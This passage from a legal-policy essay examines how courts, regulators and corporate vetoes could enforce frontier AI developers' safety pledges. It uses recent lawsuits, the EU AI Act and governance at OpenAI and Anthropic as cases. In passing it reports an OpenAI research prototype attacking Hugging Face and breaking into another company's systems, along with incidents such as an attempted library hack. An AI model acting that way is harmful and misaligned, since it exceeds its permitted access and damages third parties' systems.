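| Specific performance | A valid contract with definite terms, inadequate damages, and the claimant's own readiness to perform | As for a permanent injunction | Until the promise has been performed or expires |

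The federal test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible. Harm is irreparable if money paid later could not make up for it. California's state courts weigh the chance of success together with the harm each side would suffer before the case is decided, so a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other.

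Judge Richard Posner, who also wrote the *Walgreen* opinion, expressed this kind of balancing as a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A judge should grant the preliminary injunction if

*P* × *L* > (1 − *P*) × *C*

where *P* is the claimant's chance of winning at trial, *L* is the irreparable loss if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and *C* is the defendant's irreparable loss if the judge wrongly grants it. Suppose a three-month delay would cost a developer $500 million, and the claimant has a 40 percent chance of winning. The order is then justified if *L* exceeds $750 million. A 1 percent chance that the release would cause $100 billion of damage is equivalent to an expected loss of $1 billion, so the formula favours the order.

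A judge who applied the federal test in *Winter* strictly could refuse the order without weighing the $100 billion, because a 1 percent chance hardly makes a harm likely, however bad the outcome. This is probably the most important mismatch between injunction law and catastrophic risk. A claimant can reduce it by pointing to a smaller harm that is likely, such as further intrusions into other companies' computers.

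Claimants usually have to post security to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. A judge who accepted the developer's figure in the example could require $500 million, and few nonprofits could raise even the fee for a bond of that size. Judges sometimes accept a token sum from groups that sue in the public interest. The federal government does not have to post security in federal court, and California exempts its own public bodies.

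Either side can usually appeal immediately against a ruling on a preliminary injunction, and the order normally stays in force unless a court suspends it. In California, however, an appeal automatically suspends an order that requires the defendant to do something, but not one that only forbids an act. In *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021), the California Supreme Court explained that an order against further violations counts as forbidding an act even if the defendant has to abandon a course of conduct to comply. A claimant in California would therefore do better to ask first for an order forbidding the developer to run or copy a model, rather than one requiring it to delete the weights.

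Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court. A federal judge can impose daily fines that grow until the defendant complies, and can jail individuals. The order binds the company's officers and employees, and anyone who knowingly helps them break it. California's ordinary penalties are up to $1,000 and five days in jail for each contempt, though a judge can hold someone longer for refusing to do something they are still able to do. Intentionally breaking an injunction issued under the state's Unfair Competition Law can add a civil penalty of up to $6,000 a day. These fines would hardly affect a large developer, so a California court would have to rely mostly on the threat of jail.

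Contempt proceedings also take time. In April 2025 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed her 2021 order about payments in its App Store and referred the matter to prosecutors. Apple had introduced the offending rules fifteen months earlier. An AI developer that evaded an order in a similar way could finish several training runs before a judge ruled on the evasion.

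### Obstacles in an AI case

A claimant first needs standing, a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot gain standing in federal court by spending money to oppose the defendant's actions. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private claimants to have lost money or property, but in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's highest court counted staff time that a doctors' association had diverted to dealing with an insurer's policy. This looser rule gives nonprofits a good reason to sue AI developers in California's state courts. A promisee named in a pledge can show standing more easily because the promise was made to it, and a state attorney general needs no personal loss.

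Proving harm from an unreleased model is harder. In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, fearing it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The machine started up before the trial judge dismissed the case, and in 2010 a federal appeals court held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing. A developer will make the same argument about a model still in training.

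The evidence of danger is much stronger for AI than it was for the collider. Physicists had studied the collider's risks and found no danger, whereas OpenAI's models have already broken into another company, and the heads of several developers describe the risk of catastrophe as real. A pledge can strengthen the evidence further. If the developer has agreed that a certain test result is a reason to stop, and the verifier has reported that result, the judge can rely on a specific finding about the model. The limits on damages also support an injunction, because money is an inadequate remedy if the defendant could never pay it.

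Vague wording is a more serious problem for an injunction than for damages. A federal injunction must describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, not just by referring to another document, because people who may be jailed for disobeying it need to know what it forbids. An engineer would learn very little from an order to maintain "adequate safeguards". An order not to put the weights on any server outside the company until a named laboratory has approved them in writing would be clear enough to obey. The drafter has to be this precise, since a judge will be reluctant to add the missing detail.

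Judges are also reluctant to supervise research. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a California appeals court declined to hear an unfair competition claim about nursing home staffing, because working out the correct staffing would have meant doing a regulator's job. In a copyright case in March 2025, a judge similarly refused to stop Anthropic from training on song lyrics (Panettieri, *Generative AI Lawsuits Timeline*, 2025). According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), claimants may find it easier to get narrower commitments, guardrails or orders to preserve evidence than a broad ban on training.

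One answer is to ask the court to forbid an act rather than supervise one. In *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), an English judge forbade the soprano Johanna Wagner to sing at a rival of the theatre that had engaged her, although he could not make her sing for the theatre itself. American judges have stopped scientific work in this way. In 1984 a federal judge halted a University of California plan to spray a field with genetically altered bacteria meant to protect crops from frost. The appeals court upheld that part of the order in 1985 because the National Institutes of Health had approved the experiment without properly assessing its effects on the environment.

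The judges only had to decide whether someone had done a required assessment, not whether the bacteria were dangerous. Similarly, if a pledge forbids release without the verifier's written approval, a judge would only have to decide whether the verifier had given it. If an order needs continuing technical oversight, the court can appoint experts to provide it. For example, the 2002 antitrust judgment against Microsoft set up a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code.

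The last objection concerns free speech and applies mainly to releases of model weights. American courts presume that an order forbidding publication is unconstitutional, but in 1979 a federal judge forbade the magazine *The Progressive* to print an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

Courts haven't settled whether a model's weights count as speech. A developer would compare them to source code, which several federal courts have treated as speech, and a claimant would reply that weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads for what they express. The closest cases concern DeCSS, a short program that decrypted DVDs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order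 targeted what the program did. California's highest court also held that an injunction against publishing the program could be constitutional if it protected a trade secret. But in 2004 a lower California court lifted the injunction because so many people had already copied the program that it was no longer a secret.

A promise gives the claimant a better answer to a free speech defense. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court let a source recover damages from newspapers that had promised not to name him and then did. The newspapers had restricted themselves by promising, and the First Amendment did not excuse them from an ordinary rule about keeping promises. Courts also ordered Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, to submit his later writings for review. A developer that has promised not to publish weights before an outside review has a weaker free speech defense than one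 that has promised nothing.

### The suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop five frontier AI developers from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business.

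Their legal basis is the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop anyone who commits or "proposes to engage in" an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes the main theory as public nuisance, a harm to the health or comfort of the public. According to Swenson, the claimants allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. They also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, the kind of loss the California Supreme Court accepted in *Aetna*.

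The case rests on general California law much more than on the developers' pledges. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with incidents including the attack on Hugging Face, an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico, and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the companies' leaders on the danger. For example, Anthropic told prospective investors in November that the harm from a catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could underwrite. A company that had never made a safety pledge could have made the same admissions about risk and faced the same claim.

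The executives' admissions may be quite useful in a public nuisance case. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing that it was hazardous. Such knowledge is often the hardest part to prove, and the executives have admitted much of it. Other courts, however, have been wary of extending nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids, partly because it thought the legislature should set such policy.

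The suit's main weakness is the breadth of the order it seeks. The claimants have to persuade one judge to stop all new models at five companies with different safety records, and they have no pledge that defines what counts as safe enough to resume. Even a sympathetic judge would probably prefer a narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking skills in an environment connected to the internet. On the day after the filing, Meta declined to comment and the other companies had not responded. There seems to have been no ruling by early December.

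A narrower suit could rely directly on a pledge. The Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. A breach of the framework might therefore support an injunction as well as a fine. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed private claimants to rely on another statute even though they could not have sued under it directly. Developers would reply that the legislature did not want private enforcement, because SB 53 leaves its penalties to the attorney general. That objection would not work against a suit by the attorney general. But since a developer can rewrite its framework, an order that merely required compliance with the current version might not restrain it for long.

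### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI is the best evidence so far of how courts handle a long dispute over an AI company's founding commitments. Musk helped set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He alleged that its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, breached a charitable trust, which binds property to a charitable purpose, by turning OpenAI into a business.

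| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Musk sues in a California state court, then withdraws the case in June |
| 5 August 2024 | He files a new suit in federal court |
| 29 November 2024 | He asks for a preliminary injunction against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company |
| 4 March 2025 | Judge Gonzalez Rogers refuses it and offers an early trial |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI completes its restructuring |
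| Late April 2026 | The trial begins |
| 18 May 2026 | The jury finds that Musk sued too late, and the judge dismisses his claims |

Musk waited almost four months after filing to ask for the preliminary injunction, and the judge refused it 95 days later. She thought it debatable whether the founders' emails had created a binding trust, so Musk had not shown that he would probably win. OpenAI was then free to restructure, subject to conditions it agreed with two state attorneys general, and finished more than six months before the verdict. If the judge had found for Musk in May 2026, she would have had to undo the restructuring rather than prevent it.

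Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026) reports that Musk asked for OpenAI's for-profit company to be dismantled, Altman and Brockman to be removed, and up to $150 billion to be paid to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had missed the three-year time limit. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding". Goldman notes that this may make an appeal difficult, because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact.

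From the start, the parties disputed whether Musk had sued within the time limit. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete only in 2023, when a new investment by Microsoft removed the cap on profits. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the judge twice declined to decide the question before trial because the facts were contested. When a company abandons a pledge in stages, it is hard to tell when the time limit starts to run, and a promisee that waits for an unmistakable breach may sue too late.

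The jury reached its verdict without deciding whether a charitable trust ever existed, whether anyone breached it, or whether Microsoft helped. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk gave his money without conditions and that there was therefore no trust to enforce. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal.

The later verdict supports the judge's refusal in 2025 to halt OpenAI's restructuring. An injunction would have held up the restructuring for fourteen months over claims that she eventually dismissed as late. Courts demand early proof and security partly to avoid such mistakes. A promisee that wants an order within weeks needs a document that proves the promise without three weeks of testimony about old emails.

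### What regulators can order

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it, all without a court order. The Commission can also demand documents, have experts test the model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. Developers' duties under these rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

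The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 is about $600 million, or 600 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled any general-purpose model or fined a developer under these provisions.

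The Commission's powers also begin late in a model's life, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission probably could not have recalled the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never offered that prototype for sale. Recall works best for a hosted model and does not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

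An older European case suggests how quickly such orders can work. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an emergency order against ChatGPT over its handling of personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day. It restored the service four weeks later after making changes. However, the authority was applying privacy law rather than the AI Act, and losing one national market for a month costs a developer much less than abandoning a model.

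The Act also lets the Commission make a developer's pledge legally binding by formal decision, if the Commission has found a serious risk and the developer has offered to reduce it. The developer can then no longer change the pledge on its own.

American state attorneys general have used weaker tools, but sooner. In August 2026, fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that the company keep its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show they were safe. This last demand has the form of a good trigger, because the ban ends only when the developer proves that the tests are safe. But the letter has no legal force of its own, and OpenAI could ignore it at the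 risk of a lawsuit.

Alabama followed on 24 August with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says the state wants to know whether OpenAI broke Alabama's consumer protection laws. A subpoena can speed up detection because it reaches evidence that outsiders can't otherwise see, but it does not stop the conduct under investigation.

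| Tool | Who decides | What it can stop | Use against AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission measure | The Commission, subject to review by EU courts | Supply of a model in the EU | No restriction or recall apparent so far |
| Attorneys general's letter | The developer | Nothing directly | Fifteen states, August 2026 |
| Subpoena | The attorney general, with a court to enforce it | Nothing; it produces evidence | Alabama, August 2026 |
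| Attorney general's lawsuit | A state judge | Anything the order covers, including training | Florida, eight other states, and California |

States have to go to court for an order to stop, like anyone else. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, and the case spent part of the summer in federal court. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported its return in mid-September. On 28 September, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI barred from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In the motion, the state quotes the company's leaders on the need to slow down and argues that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

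An executive who calls for rules that cover every company has not agreed to an order against one. OpenAI made this point in its reply, saying it wanted policies for the whole industry. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the proposed order would also cover Altman personally, so he could face contempt himself.

The motion was still pending on 13 November, more than six weeks after Florida filed it. Claims Journal reports that after the filing an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The timing does not establish that the motion caused the pause, and OpenAI remains free to end it. A defendant can't usually get a case dismissed by voluntarily stopping the disputed conduct, but a pause makes it harder to persuade a judge that harm is imminent.

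Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. Most of the allegations concern children and misleading claims about safety, but some of the suits also seek to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. There is no accepted test for that, so a judge would have to define a measurable one or issue what amounts to an indefinite ban. Judges in different states could also choose different tests, and OpenAI would in practice have to satisfy the strictest because it can't train a separate model for each state.

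### Clauses that speed an order

Careful drafting can make an injunction easier to obtain. The most useful clause is probably a notice requirement, because it lets a claimant go to court before the developer acts. Musk's motion took 95 days to be decided, and a promisee might need two weeks to prepare one, so the notice period should be at least 109 days. A pledge could require 120 days' written notice to the promisee and the verifier before any release, with the planned date and the latest test results. A developer can hardly announce every internal experiment four months ahead, so for internal use the notice could cover the start of each new training run and each new class of test.

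The developer should also agree to a standstill clause, which bars it from releasing the model until a court has ruled on any motion the promisee files within the notice period. The clause has the same effect as a temporary restraining order, without needing a judge, as long as the developer obeys it. If the developer releases the model early, the promisee can prove a simple breach without having to show that the model is dangerous. A long-stop date, perhaps 60 days after the planned release, would prevent a slow court from delaying the release indefinitely.

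Many contracts state that a breach would cause irreparable harm and that the other side may have an injunction. Courts differ in how much weight they give such statements. In *Martin Marietta v. Vulcan* (2012), a building-materials company had promised to use a competitor's confidential information only for a friendly merger, but used it in a hostile takeover bid. Delaware's Court of Chancery stopped the bid for four months, and the state's highest court upheld the order, treating the contract's statement about irreparable harm as sufficient proof. In *Dominion Video Satellite v. EchoStar* (2004), a federal appeals court overturned an injunction because such a statement was not enough without other evidence of harm.

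A clause in which the developer consents to an injunction has the same limits. It is useful evidence and makes it awkward for the developer to argue against the injunction, but a judge still has to think the order is fair. The drafter should therefore record why money would be inadequate, for instance that published weights can't be recalled and that a disaster could cost more than the developer owns. A judge can rely on those reasons even in a court that gives no weight to a bare statement that money would be inadequate.

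The choice of court affects speed at least as much as the wording. The Court of Chancery, which has no juries and hears mostly business disputes, decided *Martin Marietta* less than five months after the suit began, including a trial. In July 2022 Twitter sued there to make Musk complete his purchase of the company, under a contract that expressly allowed specific performance. The judge set a trial for October, but Musk completed the purchase before it began, 107 days after Twitter sued. His own case against OpenAI, without a clear contract or an agreed court, took 651 days to reach a verdict on whether he had sued too late.

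Federal courts enforce a valid choice of forum in all but exceptional cases, and Delaware law lets parties to a contract worth at least $100,000 choose Delaware law and courts. They can also agree on a time limit of up to twenty years for suing on the contract, which would have been useful to someone in Musk's position. The forum clause binds only the parties, so a state attorney general could still sue elsewhere. The parties should also set the security for an injunction at a sum the promisee can afford, or the developer should waive it.

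None of these clauses will make an illegal contract enforceable. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together. If a court accepted that argument, none of the four could get an injunction to hold the others to the agreement.

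A state can have a developer held in contempt most quickly if a court order is already in place when the developer breaks its pledge. A state that has sued a developer can settle by agreeing on terms that the judge then issues as a court order, known as a consent decree. Florida or California could settle with OpenAI this way, with the pledge as the text of the order. After a breach, the state would have to prove only that OpenAI had disobeyed the order, and would not have to prove irreparable harm again. To change the terms, OpenAI would need the judge's permission, not just a board vote, and would normally have to show that circumstances had changed significantly.

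## Vetoes inside the company

A company can deny its managers the authority to train or release a model unless a named person or body agrees. This veto is the closest company law comes to a disabling restraint. Its holder can use it without a lawsuit, whereas even a fast court needs hours or days to halt a release and can act only after someone asks.

As with a verifier, it matters whether managers must wait for the veto holder's approval or may go ahead unless the holder objects. It also matters who can replace a holder who says no.

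### Where a company can put a veto

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Under Delaware law, the board directs a corporation's business except where the statute or the corporation's charter, its founding document, provides otherwise. A developer can therefore write a limit into its charter, such as a ban on publishing a model's weights without a named laboratory's written approval. Changing the charter normally takes a board resolution and a majority of the stockholders' votes. This process is slow and public at a company with many scattered stockholders, but founders who hold most of the votes need only persuade the board, and they probably sit on it.

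A board committee is easier to create, because the board can pass a resolution giving some of its members the power to approve or halt releases. It can usually replace those members or abolish the committee in the same way.

A special class of shares gives a firmer veto. The charter can require the consent of a particular share's holder before the company takes certain actions, and Delaware law generally requires the holder's consent to any amendment that would weaken the share's rights. The US government received such a share in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. Three months later, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary told the chief executive the government would use its veto, and the company dropped the plan.

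An outside trust that elects directors chooses people who can vote against a release. It can replace them if it dislikes how they vote, but it cannot itself veto any particular act.

| Device | Who holds the veto | Who can remove the holder | Approval or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter provision | Whoever the charter names | The board and a majority of stockholder votes, by amending the charter | Either, depending on the wording |
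| Board committee | The directors on it | The board, or whoever elects the directors | Either, depending on the resolution |
| Special share | The owner of the share | Generally nobody, without the owner's consent | Usually approval of listed acts |
| Trust that elects directors | The directors it elects, if they form a majority and agree | The trust can remove the directors; its own terms govern the trustees | Neither directly; the directors can vote a plan down |

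### Unauthorised acts are usually valid

Under section 124 of the Delaware Code, *Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires* (2026), no corporate act or transfer of property is invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to do it. ("Ultra vires" is Latin for "beyond the powers".) If a developer's charter forbids it to license a model and it does so anyway, the customer's licence is generally valid. By contrast, when Ben sells a field that he has no power to sell, the deed transfers nothing.

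Section 124 of the Delaware Code allows three kinds of lawsuit. A stockholder can sue the corporation for an injunction, the corporation can sue the responsible officers or directors to recover its losses, and the state's attorney general can sue to stop the unauthorised business or dissolve the corporation. A member of the public who fears the model cannot sue under the section.

A charter limit therefore works much like Ben's promise when Ann can get an injunction. Someone has to sue before the act. In *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau* (2012), a stockholder argued that a merger had violated the company's charter, but it had not sought an injunction before the merger closed. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Clarifies Ultra Vires Statute* reports that section 124 protected the completed deal from some such challenges, although it did not limit claims that directors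 had breached their duties. A commentator on Widener Law's blog was surprised that a court applied the section to a merger that broke the charter, because they had understood it to cover only acts outside a corporation's powers. A drafter should assume the broader reading, under which a release that breaches the charter stands once it has happened.

The section does not cover officers who lack authority to act for the company. Suppose the charter lets managers rent computing power for a large training run only with a committee's approval. A rental contract may not bind the developer if the cloud company knows of this limit and accepts an officer's signature alone, but it probably does if the cloud company had good reason to think the officer could sign. The developer should therefore send its suppliers a copy of the limit. This brings the limit close to a disabling restraint on the contract,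 though not on the use of machines the developer already owns.

Anyone can become an Anthropic stockholder now that its shares trade on Nasdaq, as they have since 19 November 2026, and section 124 sets no minimum holding. Delaware does set a minimum holding for suits over a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against its public purpose. At a listed company, the stockholders who sue must own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares. A precise ban in the charter would therefore give small stockholders a better claim than a general duty to act responsibly.

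### OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions.

At OpenAI, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee holds the veto over releases. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

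That is a power to object, but the memorandum also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If the contract requires managers to get the committee's approval before they act, the veto is much stronger. The word "effective" makes this uncertain, because someone could argue that a power to halt a release already amounts to an approval right. OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general, but the memorandum does not require it to publish the text.

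The conditions are clearer about release than about training. The committee oversees both how OpenAI develops models and how it deploys them, but the strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release. Halting a release would not have stopped the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was using it only internally.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that, on safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. A director who votes to delay a release therefore has a complete answer to an investor who complains about lost sales. The rule is less helpful when directors sincerely believe that releasing the model quickly serves the mission.

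The nonprofit's board can change who sits on the committee. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings and receives its information. At least one other nonprofit director had to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. The rest can serve on both boards, so the people who oversee a decision to release a model may have helped to make it. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, which seems a weak safeguard.

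The nonprofit also holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create other shares that vote on directors, among other things. The list does not include training or releasing a model. A drafter could add both to such a list, so that the charter, rather than a contract, would require the nonprofit board's approval.

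Ending the memorandum takes both parties' written consent, so these conditions are much firmer than a framework OpenAI can rewrite alone. The committee's power to halt releases is less secure. Under the memorandum, the committee "will continue to have" this power, but OpenAI need only give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to it, with no set number of days. Four other changes, including a change of control or of the company's mission, require 21 days' notice. The attorney general can use the notice to prepare a lawsuit, which would go to the San Francisco Superior Court, but he has no right to refuse the change himself.

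Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise letters against the restructuring, still counted the committee's powers among its "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. But Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was illusory because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

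Outsiders can't easily test that claim. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed until OpenAI took certain precautions. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a quietly effective committee from one that approves everything. Requiring the committee to publish the date and result of each decision, perhaps some months later, would let them do so without revealing technical details.

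### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic relies on an outside trust to elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) said the five trustees would have no financial interest in the company and would elect a majority of its board within four years, using a special class of shares called Class T. Anthropic must also notify the trustees before certain major actions, which lets them respond but does not let them block the action.

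John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers. They explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The trustees can request information from Anthropic, which may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidentiality. The company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce the trust agreement, but the public, whose interests the Trust is supposed to protect, cannot.

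The 2023 terms also let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental structure and said the required majority would rise over time. Neither account gives the percentages. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such override in the charter as of October 2026 and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

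The same analysis shows how a vacancy can weaken a majority. The Trust was entitled to four of the seven board seats, but one of its directors had resigned in May and it had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders. One of the stockholders' three, chief executive Dario Amodei, was entitled to break a tie. For at least about five months, the Trust's directors could not have stopped a release that the other three supported.

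Anthropic then sold shares to the public, under terms that give its founders more power than before. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors but has no vote on other matters put to stockholders generally. A company owned by the seven co-founders gets a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the general vote. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the Trust has four board seats and the founders have three. Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale closed on 20 November, so this structure should now be in force.

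Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders' special share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days, while the Trust's special share has no expiry date. If the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes follow those of the ordinary stockholders.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says that the Trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. The second account fits the filing's cover better, since the cover gives the Trust only the power to choose directors. To stop a release, trustees would have to persuade or replace those directors, which would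 probably take longer than a direct order from a committee.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If so, the people whose work a veto would interrupt could agree to override it. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and its membership gives this some support. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains of the five original trustees, and those who left include the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In October the other three trustees were a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist who advises the government on security. They may judge risk very well, but they would need specialists to explain a disputed test result.

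The Trust's right to approve some decisions under Anthropic's scaling policy is not secure either, because the board can amend the policy. There seems to be no public report of the Trust or its directors blocking a model. Vonk writes that the founders' letter in the prospectus cites a model that Anthropic at first held back because of its hacking ability, as an example of moving more slowly for safety. The letter presents this as the company's own choice. Managers can make such choices without a veto, which is meant for the occasions when they don't.

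### The board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They did not need a court's approval or a stockholder vote to do so. By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees were threatening to join him there unless the board resigned. OpenAI announced his return late on Tuesday, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

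The board had used its authority within a day, but it lost the dispute in less than five days. Microsoft had no seat on the board and the employees had no vote, but OpenAI could hardly operate without its staff or Microsoft's computers. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's restructuring effort to Altman's dismissal and return.

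The directors who dismissed Altman were not vetoing a model. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that they had acted within their authority, and that they had dismissed him over a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. Removing a popular chief executive is also much more provocative than delaying one product, and employees who would resign over a dismissal might only complain about a delay. The crisis is therefore weaker evidence about a narrow veto than critics sometimes suggest.

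Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The directors had the legal authority to halt the launch, but nobody had asked them. In the same period, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. That requirement did not stop Microsoft from running small tests of an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the safety board had reviewed them, as Microsoft acknowledged in 2024.

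### How much the speed is worth

An internal veto is the fastest legal stop if the holder knows what is happening and managers obey. A committee can meet by telephone and give an order the same afternoon, whereas Musk waited 95 days for a ruling on his motion. The holder can also act on a suspicion that would not satisfy a judge. In the timing condition, *J* and *S* shrink to hours.

*D*, the time it takes to detect the trigger, may not shrink, because the veto holder usually gets its information from the managers it is supposed to restrain. Requiring the holder's approval helps, because managers who want to go ahead must then bring it the plan. It also gives them a reason to answer the holder's questions promptly, whereas they gain by delaying if the holder can only object. For internal use, the holder could approve classes of tests and have its own access to the security alerts.

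Dependence is harder to fix. Directors who owe their seats to the founders may hesitate to veto a decision, and those who do may lose their seats before the next one. Complete outsiders know less about the models and, if they face no consequences for a veto, may use it too often. Delaware's Court of Chancery can quickly decide who validly holds a corporate office, but this protects veto holders only from unlawful dismissal.

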